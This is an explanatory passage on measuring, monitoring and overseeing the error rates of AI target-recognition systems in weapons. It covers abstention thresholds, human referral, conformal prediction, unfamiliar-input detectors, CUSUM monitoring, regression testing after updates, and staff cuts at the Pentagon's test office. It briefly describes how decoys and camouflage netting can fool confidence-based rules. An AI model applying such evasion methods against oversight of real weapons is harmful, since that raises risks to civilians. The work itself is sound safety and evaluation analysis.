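On the range, requiring a confidence score of at least 90 per cent means refusing 60 per cent of the cases and cuts the error rate from 18 to 5 per cent. A commander who chose that minimum because of the range results would get an error rate of 43 per cent in snow, where the system would refuse 70 per cent of the cases.

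Abstention depends on how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, which is a different property from calibration. If every score on the range were ten points lower, the calibration would be poor but the curve would be the same, and the team would only need to lower its minimum score. Sometimes wrong answers score higher than right ones. *Structured SIR* (2026), a paper on aligning three-dimensional images, found that poorly calibrated models were slightly more uncertain where they were most accurate, so refusing their least certain results would tend to discard the best ones. Karlson and colleagues likewise found confidence to be a poor guide to large aiming errors.

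An enemy can exploit the rule with decoys that score high or camouflage that makes real targets score low. Suppose 100 inflatable tanks, all of which score above 90 per cent, join the 1,000 objects on the range. With the 90 per cent minimum, the weapon now decides 500 cases and gets 120 of them wrong, an error rate of 24 per cent instead of 5. Netting that lowers the scores of real tanks below the minimum protects them, because the weapon then does not attack. Stadelmann and colleagues accept that calibrated scores and similar methods can help manage uncertainty, but they warn that learned models "can fail confidently in unexpected ways" whatever method is used.

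### Referring cases to a person

A system can also pass its doubtful cases to an analyst. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, who worked at the U.S. Army War College, propose a way to choose those cases in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a paper hosted by West Point and apparently from 2022. They have in mind a large war with thousands of targets a day, many of them found by software in satellite images.

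Lowrance and colleagues want to shorten the queue of detections waiting to be checked. If 2,000 detections arrive at once and ten analysts each need a minute per detection, checking everything takes three hours and 20 minutes, and many of the vehicles will have moved by then. With the 90 per cent minimum from the table, the analysts would check 60 per cent of the detections, which takes two hours. Lowrance and colleagues think a single fixed minimum is too crude, because a high one gives the analysts too much to check and a low one lets mistakes through.

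Their controller has two inputs, each from 0 to 100: the recogniser's confidence and the commander's tolerance of risk, set with a dial. It sorts both into overlapping categories. In their example, a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high", and a risk tolerance of 33 as half "low" and half "moderate". Nine rules assign a level of human involvement, from 0 (minimum) to 1 (maximum), to each pair of categories. Four of the rules apply in the example, each with a weight of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), and the controller averages their results. If the average is above 0.75, a person verifies every step. If it is below 0.25, software carries out every step except the last. In between, a person steps in only if the recogniser's confidence or the estimated risk of unintended harm fails a strict threshold. A person always gives the final authorisation to fire.

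Lowrance and colleagues did not test the controller. They present a design, and name experiments with it as future work.

The design also relies on the confidence score reflecting how likely the recogniser is to be right. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained on exposed vehicles in summer is likely to make mistakes on partly hidden ones in winter, but neither of the controller's inputs reflects the change of season. Simpson's recogniser would have counted as highly confident, so a commander with a high risk tolerance would have received its mostly wrong answers with the least human checking. The controller also can't refer a target for human review if the recogniser never detected it, so Lowrance and colleagues recommend that analysts spot-check the raw images for missed targets.

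A useful test would measure how accurate people are on the referred cases. These are likely to be harder than average, so the 84 per cent accuracy reported for Maven's human analysts would not apply. The test would also measure how often the person who gives final authorisation rejects a wrong target, which the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado failed to do. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) similarly argues that evaluating one software component's calibration is not enough, because a better design for the component that uses its scores can partly compensate for bad scores.

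### Conformal prediction, step by step

Neither calibration nor abstention guarantees an error rate. Conformal prediction, which the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, does under one condition. It produces a set of possible labels that contains the true label at a rate the user chooses. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) stresses that the method builds on an existing model rather than solving the prediction problem from scratch.

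*Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) describes split conformal prediction, the standard version. Suppose a team wants the set to contain the true label 90 per cent of the time, so the permitted miss rate, ε, is 0.1.

1. The team holds back N labelled images that play no part in training, say 99.
2. For each one, it subtracts the model's score for the true label from 1. A tank to which the model gave 0.8 for "tank" gets 0.2. A high result means that the model rated the truth unlikely.
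3. It sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as its threshold. Here that is the 90th, and suppose its value is 0.7.
4. For each new image, the set includes every label whose result is 0.7 or less, meaning every label to which the model gives a score of at least 0.3.

If the model gives a new image 0.55 for "tank", 0.35 for "lorry" and 0.10 for "tractor", the prediction set contains tank and lorry. If it gives 0.92 for "tank", the set contains only tank. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same rule to set the threshold for safety alerts at a chosen miss rate.

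If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its result for the true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the lowest 90 at least 90 per cent of the time, and the true label is then in the set. This proof does not require the model to be good, but a poor model produces larger sets, and a set that lists every label is useless even though it always contains the true one.

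### What a weapon could do with the sets

A cautious rule might let a weapon attack only if the set contains at least one label and every label in it is a valid target. The weapon would then attack a wrong object only when the true label is missing from the set, which happens for at most 10 per cent of objects. This guarantee is weak where targets are rare. Among 1,000 objects with 20 valid targets, it allows 100 misses. If all 100 were tractors and the weapon attacked them, at least five in six of its attacks would be on tractors.

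*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) determines error rates for systems that may abstain, using conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible labels. Suppose the only labels are "target" and "not a target", and the system decides only when the set contains exactly one. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the sets contain one label and the rest contain both. A set with both labels always includes the true one, so if 5 per cent of all sets omit the true label, those errors all fall among the 60 per cent of cases the system decides. The error rate on decided cases is then 5/60, or 8.3 per cent.

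Conformal risk control extends the method from missing labels to other kinds of loss. *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) explains that it keeps the expected loss below a preset level, and that the user can choose the loss. For a weapon, the loss might be 1 for a wrong-target attack and 0 for anything else. A team with N held-back images can then lower its attack threshold for as long as

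(wrong-target attacks on the held-back images + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ permitted rate

With 999 images and a permitted rate of 1 per cent, the rule allows up to nine wrong-target attacks. It works only if a stricter threshold never causes more wrong-target attacks, which is true when the weapon judges each object separately.

### An average over cases

*Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) states that the conformal guarantee holds on average over both the new cases and the held-back ones. It does not hold for each scene. Suppose the sets contain the true label 95 per cent of the time on sand, which makes up 80 per cent of cases, and 70 per cent of the time on snow, which makes up the rest. The average is the guaranteed 90 per cent, but for a unit that fights only in snow, the sets contain the true label only 70 per cent of the time. The guarantee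 would also hold if all the weapons in a force failed together in one scene out of ten and worked perfectly in the other nine.

The threshold's true rate also depends on which images happen to be held back. With 99 held-back images and a target of 90 per cent, about 6 per cent of teams would get a threshold whose true rate is below 85 per cent. With 999 images, the true rate is typically within about a percentage point of the target.

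If a team sets a separate threshold for each group of cases, the guarantee holds within each group. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024) applies this method to forecasts of deaths in war. Separate thresholds require more data, since a guaranteed rate of 99 per cent needs at least 99 held-back images in each group, or 1.4 million across the 14,400 combinations of conditions counted earlier. The weapon must also detect which combination it is in.

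Grouping by the true kind of object is more practical, because the group does not have to be known in advance. The weapon tests each label against that label's own threshold. At most one bus in ten would then have "bus" missing from its set, whether buses make up 1 or 30 per cent of the objects. The guarantee still holds if the mix of objects changes, but it may not hold if the buses look different from the ones in the test.

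### When test and use cases are not exchangeable

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which *Statistical Management of the False Discovery Rate in Medical Instance Segmentation* (2025) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same however the data points are reordered. If someone shuffled the test cases together with the cases in use, nobody could tell from the data which were which. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. It fails when ninety-nine video frames show one tank and another frame shows a different tank, or when the range images come from summer and the combat images from winter.

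*Self-supervised conformal prediction for uncertainty quantification in Poisson imaging problems* (2025) warns that the prediction sets may be inaccurate after a distribution shift. Under the earlier bound, the guaranteed rate falls by at most the total variation distance, δ, so a rate of 90 per cent could drop to 40 per cent if δ is 0.5.

A weighted version can restore the guarantee if only the images have changed. Analysts give each held-back image a weight equal to how much more often that kind of image occurs in use than in the test. If snow makes up 20 per cent of the test and 70 per cent of use, each snow image gets a weight of 3.5 and every other image 0.375. They then choose the threshold from the weighted ranking. This threshold is less precise, because 1,000 images with these weights provide only about as much information as 390 unweighted ones. The guarantee also depends on the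 accuracy of the weights, which are about as hard to estimate as δ. If the enemy starts using a kind of netting that no held-back image shows, weighting cannot correct for it.

Other versions tolerate drift without knowing its cause. One adjusts the working miss rate after every case:

next ε = current ε + γ × (target ε − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set omitted the true label and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 0.10 and a γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The changes balance when one case in ten is a miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10 per cent however the data change, even if an enemy chooses them. This guarantee does not cover any particular week or scene, and the method needs the true label after every decision, which is rarely available when a munition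 destroys itself in the attack.

Another version gives recent cases more weight and lowers the guaranteed rate by an amount that grows with the drift. Users usually can't measure that amount, so they don't know what rate is still guaranteed.

Researchers have begun to test conformal methods on target recognition. In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024) produced prediction sets for vehicles in radar images, using a small amount of measured data for both training and calibration. The measured data matter because simulated images would not be exchangeable with real ones. For the same reason, a guarantee based on one collection of radar images applies only to further images of the same kind, and images from a new theatre of war may differ.

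### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A recogniser trained on ten kinds of vehicle has to divide 100 per cent of its confidence among those ten, even when the object is an ambulance and ambulances are not one of them. Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to flag such unfamiliar objects before the weapon acts on the classification. Low confidence is one possible sign that an object is unfamiliar. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives two reasons why a confidence threshold is not enough: the range of possible unknown objects is enormous, and manipulated images can receive high confidence.

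Many detectors of unfamiliar images measure how far an image lies from the training images, using the numbers in the recogniser's second-to-last layer as coordinates. Others switch off random parts of the network several times and check how much the answer varies. Conformal prediction can also detect unfamiliar objects. In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) used it to build sets of possible labels that are empty when an object resembles none of the training examples.

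Researchers score these detectors in two main ways. The first is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The second is the false positive rate at 95 per cent true positives. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts familiar images as positives, so this rate is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. Some papers count unfamiliar images as positives, so their false positives are familiar images wrongly flagged as unfamiliar.

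A method with a respectable AUROC can still perform very poorly at a usable threshold. In a comparison on small everyday photographs in *ARES* (2025), plain confidence had an average AUROC of 0.73 but accepted 84 per cent of the unfamiliar images. A better method had an AUROC of 0.87 and still accepted 45 per cent. If a weapon using plain confidence had the same error rates and encountered 950 familiar objects and 50 unfamiliar ones, it would flag about 48 familiar objects and only eight unfamiliar ones. It would accept the other 42 unfamiliar objects.

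### Tests on radar images

Military research on measuring a model's uncertainty is recent. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) told Pentagon evaluators that detecting outliers was important for robust models, but left it out of its advice on testing. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar target recognition, still lists measuring uncertainty among directions for future research.

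Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, tested whether networks could recognise ten kinds of target and reject other vehicles. The networks trained mostly on simulated radar images, which included three kinds of vehicle labelled as unknown. The tests used measured images, including some kinds of vehicle that were not in the training data. The table gives results for single networks and for the averaged output of 25 networks.

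| Networks | Measured images in training | AUROC | Targets identified correctly | All vehicles correct, with "unknown" as a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.823 | 43% | 41% |
| 1 | 250 | 0.912 | 86% | 71% |
| 25 | 0 | 0.797 | 35% | 32% |
| 25 | 250 | 0.952 | 92% | 74% |

Adding 250 measured images helped much more than adding 24 networks, and averaging networks trained only on simulated images made the results worse. Even the best combination was wrong about a quarter of the time at the chosen threshold. Flynn and colleagues attribute this largely to the system classifying unknown vehicles as one of two target types. A weapon that made these errors would attack the wrong vehicles.

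Results can also depend heavily on which object is unfamiliar. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, used two collections of satellite radar images of civilian ships. They left one kind of ship out of training at a time and checked whether different scores could pick it out. They repeated this with six pretrained models, and the table gives the best AUROC among the six.

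| Collection | Unfamiliar ship | Low confidence | Variation between runs | Distance from known kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| FUSARShip | Fishing | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Distance worked well for tankers in one collection but was no better than guessing for tankers in the other. Where low confidence has an AUROC below 0.5, the models tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar ships than about the familiar ones. Each figure is the best of six, so a user who had to choose a model in advance would probably do worse. Variation between runs might do better in other designs, since Awais and colleagues switched off parts of the small final classifier, not of the whole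 network.

They also found that distance was much less useful for catching ordinary mistakes among known ships, where its AUROC was often near 0.5. A weapon would therefore need separate checks for unfamiliar objects and for familiar ones that are hard to tell apart.

A detector's flags may not indicate how accurate the recogniser is, either. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues at U.S. Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types, with heavy random noise added. Their detector flagged an image if its distance to the nearest training image exceeded the same distance for 99 per cent of the training images. The ranges below cover four networks that they examined closely.

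| Images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, from a higher angle (30 degrees) | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, or pure noise | 100% | Not applicable |

The detector flagged the images that had nothing to do with vehicles. It also helped somewhat with measured images from similar angles, where the networks were right on 76 to 92 per cent of the images that passed and 52 to 78 per cent of those flagged. For the most accurate network, declining to classify the flagged third of these images would have cut the error rate from 13 to 8 per cent. These results are slightly too favourable, because Rainey and colleagues chose the amount of training noise by checking accuracy on some of the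 same images.

On simulated images without noise, the same rule would have made that network refuse 91 per cent of them, giving up about 1,135 correct answers to avoid 83 wrong ones. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the detector is not a good proxy for accuracy. From the higher angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. Images that passed the check were not reliably classified either. With another of the four networks, only 14 of the 114 images passed as familiar, and the network misclassified nine of those 14.

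## Tracking error rates after fielding and after software updates

A recogniser's error rate can change after testing, so a commander needs to know the current rate. The U.S. Department of Defense guidebook says testing must continue after a weapon enters service, because testers often cannot cover every use beforehand and many of the most serious failures are very rare. It recommends monitoring fielded systems through data logs, telemetry and user reports, and employing teams to try to make them fail.

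### Reliability growth curves

When engineers test a new machine, repair whatever breaks and carry on testing, failures usually become rarer. Reliability growth curves describe this improvement. The team logs each failure against total test time, T, and fits a power law to the running total of failures, N:

N(T) = λT^β

If β is 1, failures occur at a constant rate, and if it is below 1, they are becoming rarer. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, βN/T.

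Suppose a drone's software makes 16 incorrect decisions in its first 100 flight hours and 32 in its first 400. The total doubled while the time quadrupled, so β is 0.5 and λ is 1.6. The average over the whole test is eight incorrect decisions per 100 hours, but the current rate is only half of that, or four. If the trend continues, the rate will fall to two per 100 hours after 1,600 hours and to one after 6,400. (In practice analysts fit the curve to the time of every failure, not to two totals.)

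The guidebook recommends plotting incorrect decisions and loss of control in this way, as well as major and minor failures. A programme manager could then estimate when a system will be good enough, or see that it is falling behind. The guidebook gives no example of a curve fitted to a real autonomous system, and its suggested further reading is about reliability growth in general.

It also warns that "most models do not account for environmental changes", which is a serious limitation for a recogniser. Suppose the drone flew its first 400 hours in summer and makes 12 incorrect decisions per 100 hours in winter. After 200 hours of winter flying, the log contains 56 incorrect decisions in 600 hours. A curve fitted to the whole log gives a current rate of between six and seven per 100 hours, about half the true rate, and predicts that the rate will keep falling.

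The method also assumes that fixing one fault does not cause another. This is usually true when the fix is a stronger bracket, but much less certain when it is a retrained recogniser. Growth curves are therefore most useful during development, when the team controls the conditions and can repeat old tests after each change. After fielding, it is more urgent to detect increases in the error rate.

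### A running score for wrong-target attacks

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong object in 1 per cent of engagements, and its users want to know quickly if this rises to 5 per cent. They could use the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running score instead of comparing totals for fixed periods. With monthly totals, a bad month might be chance, and a rise that began mid-month would be averaged with the lower rate before it.

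After each engagement, the analyst adds the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at 5 per cent than at 1 per cent. A wrong-target attack is five times as likely, so it adds ln 5, or 1.609. A correct attack is slightly less likely, so it adds ln(0.95/0.99), or −0.041. Dividing both by 0.041 gives a score that a clerk could keep on paper:

- add 39 points for each wrong-target attack
- subtract 1 point for each correct attack
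- if the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.

The analyst raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. The reset stops a long good record from hiding a recent change. Keevers's method for naval gunfire could hide such a change because old hits still counted in full after the jamming began.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the users will accept. If they will accept no more than one per 1,000 engagements on average, a standard proof shows that a threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.9, is high enough. That equals 168 points. When the true error rate is 5 per cent, the score rises by an average of 0.05 × 39 − 0.95 × 1, or one point, per engagement. The score therefore takes roughly 170 engagements to reach the threshold, and about eight of them are wrong-target attacks.

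The proof gives a much higher threshold than necessary, though. With a threshold of 168 points, false alarms would actually occur about once in 70,000 engagements. An exact calculation shows that 71 points is enough to keep them to one in 1,000. The table gives the average number of engagements before an alarm, starting from a score of zero.

| True rate of wrong-target attacks | Threshold of 168 points | Threshold of 71 points |
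|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 70,000 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 260 |
| 5% | 160 | 60 |

The exact figure of 160 is a little lower than the simple estimate of 170. At the lower threshold, users would detect the rise after about three wrong-target attacks instead of eight, so they should calculate the threshold for their own case rather than rely on the general guarantee. A smaller rise takes much longer to detect because the scoring is based on a rise to 5 per cent.

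These figures also assume that engagements are independent. If one scene makes half of a group of weapons attack the wrong objects, the score jumps by hundreds of points, and false alarms become more frequent than the table shows. Scoring whole missions instead of single weapons would reduce this problem. An alarm does not show what caused it. More tractors on the roads can raise the rate of wrong-target attacks as much as a worse recogniser can, but in either case the commander has reason to stop and investigate.

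### Intervals that remain valid at every check

A commander may want an estimate of the error rate as well as an alarm. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is valid only if the analyst decides in advance when to calculate it. An analyst who recalculates it after every engagement until it excludes 1 per cent will eventually get that result, even if the true rate is exactly 1 per cent.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each engagement, with a 95 per cent chance that all of them contain the true rate, so the analyst can check the results as often as she likes and stop whenever she wants. To build one for wrong-target attacks, she calculates how probable the results would be under each possible rate, averages those probabilities over all rates from 0 to 100 per cent, and excludes any rate whose probability is one-twentieth of the average or less. If the true rate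 is constant, the chance that she ever excludes it is at most one in 20.

The drawback of a confidence sequence is its wider intervals. After ten wrong-target attacks in 1,000 engagements, the ordinary interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, while the confidence sequence gives about 0.2 to 2.8 per cent.

Confidence sequences are slow to reveal a change because they use the whole record. If the error rate is 5 per cent from the first engagement, the interval will typically exclude 1 per cent after about 150 engagements. If the rate is 1 per cent for 1,000 engagements and then rises to 5 per cent, the interval takes about 425 more engagements to exclude 1 per cent, including 21 wrong-target attacks. The CUSUM with a threshold of 71 detects the same rise after about 60. A confidence sequence is therefore better for checking whether a new weapon meets its requirement, and a CUSUM is better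 for detecting that an established weapon has got worse. Both methods require someone to identify which attacks were on the wrong target.

### Finding out which attacks were wrong

On a test range, testers know what every object is because they placed it there. In war, someone has to identify the objects afterwards from aerial images, intercepted messages or a visit to the site. The results of this process, called damage assessment, arrive late, cover only some attacks and may be biased.

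Delay is the simplest of these problems to allow for. If a force carries out 100 attacks a week and assessments take two weeks, it will carry out another 200 attacks before the alarm is raised. At a 5 per cent error rate, ten of those will hit the wrong objects, in addition to the three errors required to trigger the CUSUM alarm.

Missing results cause more uncertainty. Suppose assessors reach a conclusion on 400 of 1,000 attacks and find four were wrong. If nothing is known about the other 600, the true error rate could be from 0.4 to 60.4 per cent. An analyst who reports 1 per cent is assuming that the unassessed attacks resemble the assessed ones. The Ukrainian counts of Excalibur hits had a similar weakness, because nobody observed many of the later shots.

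That assumption is often doubtful. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 attacks hit wrong objects. Assessors get usable images of 60 per cent of the real targets, which lie in areas that drones already watch, but only 20 per cent of the wrong objects. They mistake half of the wrong objects they have images of for military vehicles, because a burnt tractor looks much like a burnt army truck. They therefore record five wrong-target attacks in 580, or 0.9 per cent. The true rate is 5 per cent, yet the CUSUM score would fall on average. The recorded rate can also be too high, since relatives and journalists may report an attack on a bus while nobody reports one on an isolated army truck.

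The weapon could transmit its last images before impact for an analyst to label. This is quick and could cover most attacks. But an analyst who sees the same netting from the same angle may make the same mistake as the recogniser, and transmission is likely to fail where jamming is heaviest.

A better approach is to investigate a random sample of attacks thoroughly. If investigators examine one attack in five, the CUSUM still needs about 60 results, so it raises an alarm only after about 300 attacks, 15 of them wrong. That is slow, but the estimate is unbiased if investigators can resolve nearly all the sampled cases. If they drop the sites they can't reach, much of the old bias returns.

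None of this counts the real targets that the weapon ignored. Those cases leave no strike damage to inspect, so someone has to estimate their number by searching recordings of flights that ended without an attack.

### Signals that need no labels

Because labels are scarce, engineers also monitor things they can measure without them. One is input drift, a change in the overall pattern of images, which they can look for by comparing this week's images with the test images. (The detectors of unfamiliar inputs described earlier judge one image at a time.)

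With enough images, such a comparison can detect harmless changes. Given 10,000 images from each period, a shift in average brightness of one-twentieth of its normal spread is statistically unmistakable, though it may not change any classifications. Rainey and colleagues' detector had the same weakness with single images. Missing a harmful change is more dangerous, and the comparison can miss a concept shift, such as the enemy's use of captured tanks, because the images may not change at all.

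The share of objects that the recogniser reports as targets is also easy to monitor, but a rise can come from either more real targets or a higher false report rate. The earlier recogniser reports 95 per cent of targets and 2 per cent of other objects. Where one object in 50 is a target, it reports about 3.9 per cent of all objects as targets. This share would rise to about 6.7 per cent if real targets increased from 2 to 5 per cent of objects, and 71 per cent of target reports would then be correct. It would rise by about the same amount if the false report rate increased from 2 to 4.8 per cent instead, but only 29 per cent of target reports would then be correct.

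Disagreement between models gives firmer evidence. The glossary of *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the US Department of Defense's rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, describes differential testing, in which testers compare similar programs and treat inconsistent outputs as signs of a fault. If two recognisers disagree about whether an object is a target, one of them must be wrong. Their error rates therefore add up to at least the share of images on which they disagree. If they disagree on 6 per cent of images, at least one has an error rate of 3 per cent or more.

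Agreement between two recognisers is much weaker evidence about their error rates. Suppose each is wrong on 1 per cent of images and they disagree on 0.8 per cent. The enemy then introduces netting that fools both of them on another 4 per cent. Both error rates rise to 5 per cent, but the disagreement rate stays at 0.8 per cent. The high error correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues measured suggest that such shared mistakes would be common.

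CNAS (2025), the think tank that published Scharre's paper on operational risk, likewise warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. It recommends that developers, testers and operators revise the measures together. Input drift and disagreement are reasonable grounds for investigating more attacks, and a sharp change in either may justify a pause. A week with little of either is weak evidence that the error rate has stayed low.

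### What an update does to earlier evidence

After an update, the record that all these methods rely on describes the old version. Starting again would be very expensive, because showing an error rate below 1 per cent takes 299 error-free trials, and a developer who releases a version every month would need 3,588 a year. Some of the earlier evidence still applies, however. The table assumes that the update changes only the recogniser.

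| Evidence from the old version | Use after the update |
|---|---|
| Reliability of the airframe, effect of the warhead | Still valid |
| CEP around the chosen aimpoint | Valid if the aiming software is unchanged |
| Labelled images | Still valid, but the new version has to classify them afresh |
| The mix of objects in the area | Valid until the area or the traffic changes |
| The recogniser's error rates | Only a starting point for comparison |
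| Operators' experience of when to distrust it | Possibly misleading |

The first two rows depend on knowing that the update did not change the other software. The U.S. Department of Defense guidebook recommends code isolation, the separation of critical from noncritical software. Even when code is isolated, a new detector can place its bounding boxes differently, which changes the distance between the aimpoint and the target's centre.

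Recorded images can also help with the error rates, because a team can run both versions on them and compare the answers. For a choice between "target" and "not a target", the new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of images on which they disagree

Say the old version has an error rate of 1 per cent, and the two versions disagree on 100 of 20,000 recorded images, or 0.5 per cent. Analysts then know, without labelling any of these images, that the new version's error rate on images of this kind is at most 1.5 per cent. If they label the 100 disagreements and find that the new version corrected 70 errors and introduced 30, the error rate has fallen by 40 in 20,000, from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent. They can also check whether any of the 30 new errors involve buses.

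Comparing the old and new versions on recorded sensor data is one of the cheapest ways to assess an update using evidence from the old version, but it has limits. The recordings show what the old version's sensor saw on the routes it flew, and a new version that turns towards different objects will receive different images. If the developer used the recordings in retraining, the comparison will overstate the new version's accuracy. The recordings also cover only past conditions, and developers usually update the software because conditions have changed.

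Frequent updates also interfere with monitoring. The CUSUM with a threshold of 71 takes about 60 engagements to detect a rise to 5 per cent. If analysts reset the score with each version, and each version lasts only 30 engagements, they will often retire a bad version without noticing that it was bad. They can instead keep one score for the weapon across all versions, and a separate score for each version if there are enough engagements.

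### Deciding when to test again

Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests after a change to check that the software still passes them. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires it for changes made after initial operational testing, to check that critical safety features have not degraded. Ordinary software can be required to pass every old test, but a retrained recogniser will nearly always fail on some images that its predecessor got right, so someone has to decide how many new errors, and of what kind, are acceptable.

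A rule that forbids any increase in errors in any condition would be too strict, because with 100 conditions, a new version exactly as good as the old one will almost certainly do worse in some of them by chance. A more workable rule might allow a small increase in each condition, with a confidence limit on its size, and forbid any new error on a fixed set of buses, ambulances and similar objects. The team should set the rule before seeing the results.

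The Pentagon's current manual sets out many of the procedures needed for this tracking. It took effect on 9 December 2024, and *DoW Issuances*, the Department of Defense's official list of such documents, still listed it with no recorded changes in July 2026. The programme manager must define what will trigger further operational testing after fielding. A monitoring plan must identify changes in the design or the environment that may require new tests. Test plans must state how often developers retrain the models and what regression tests follow, record the versions of models and data, and relate changes in performance to earlier tests.

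The manual also requires test organisations to make it possible to detect data drift promptly. They must support ways to alert users, disengage the system, or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode if it performs poorly. Returning to an earlier version works well if the update caused the fault. If both versions share the fault, a safer mode, such as requiring a person to approve each attack, may be better.

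To keep regression tests valid, the manual requires an independent test set that testers never share with developers and that has no images in common with the data used for training or earlier tests. The set should include unfamiliar examples and grow over time. Even so, developers who learn their score after every release can gradually tune their models to a test set they never see.

The manual does not specify how large a rise in errors should trigger a new test, or how quickly anyone must detect it. Leaving those criteria to each programme is reasonable for a document that covers everything from missile defence to software aids, but two similar weapons could then follow very different rules. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, until test procedures for them mature. It does cover the recognisers discussed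 here, which learn from labelled images.

### The shrinking test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which issued the manual, lost much of its staff less than six months later. In the Department of Defense memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed delivery of the best systems. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and that the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

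The office has since regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the U.S. Congress's audit agency, gives the number of authorised civilian positions in each part of the office. These are the totals for its main groups:

| Civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, naval, land and space warfare | 62 | 17 | 28 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
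| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Accounts of the office's earlier size vary. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian positions before the cuts, while a defence official in 2025 put the civilian staff at 82. By either count, the office had lost a large part of its civilian workforce and only partly recovered.

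The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The workload per position in the warfare areas still rose from about four programmes to about six. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. According to Military Times, they pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, which includes the kind of jamming that ruined Excalibur's accuracy.

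The military services have their own test teams, but the cuts have reduced the independent check on their tests. That check is weakest where updates are likely to come fastest. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on the "middle tier" pathway, a streamlined route for fielding new capabilities quickly. The manual applies to AI-enabled systems on every pathway, but the office approves exceptions to it only for systems on its oversight list.

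Hegseth has argued that the Pentagon should accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations. This argument has some merit for a recogniser that an enemy has learned to fool, because a correction that arrives after months of testing may be useless. But faster releases make it more important to measure errors in the field, which takes analysts and stored data. Without old test data, a team cannot rerun old tests on a new version. GAO found that a work stoppage on a support contract had disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and asked whether the department needs its own repository instead of one run by a contractor.

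In a separate report, GAO also made 13 recommendations on test policy, including that the department require iterative testing and continuing input from users. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. As of June 2026, the test office was analysing its staffing and workload in response to questions from Congress. GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened.

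Outsiders now have less chance of identifying a change in a weapon's error rate. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's testing office removed its annual reports from public view, including ones that had been available for years, and that readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official said that adversaries could use AI tools to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is plausible, but outsiders could compare the Excalibur artillery shell's record in Ukraine with its test results only because the office had published its assessment of the shell.

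## What accuracy evidence a decision to field a weapon needs

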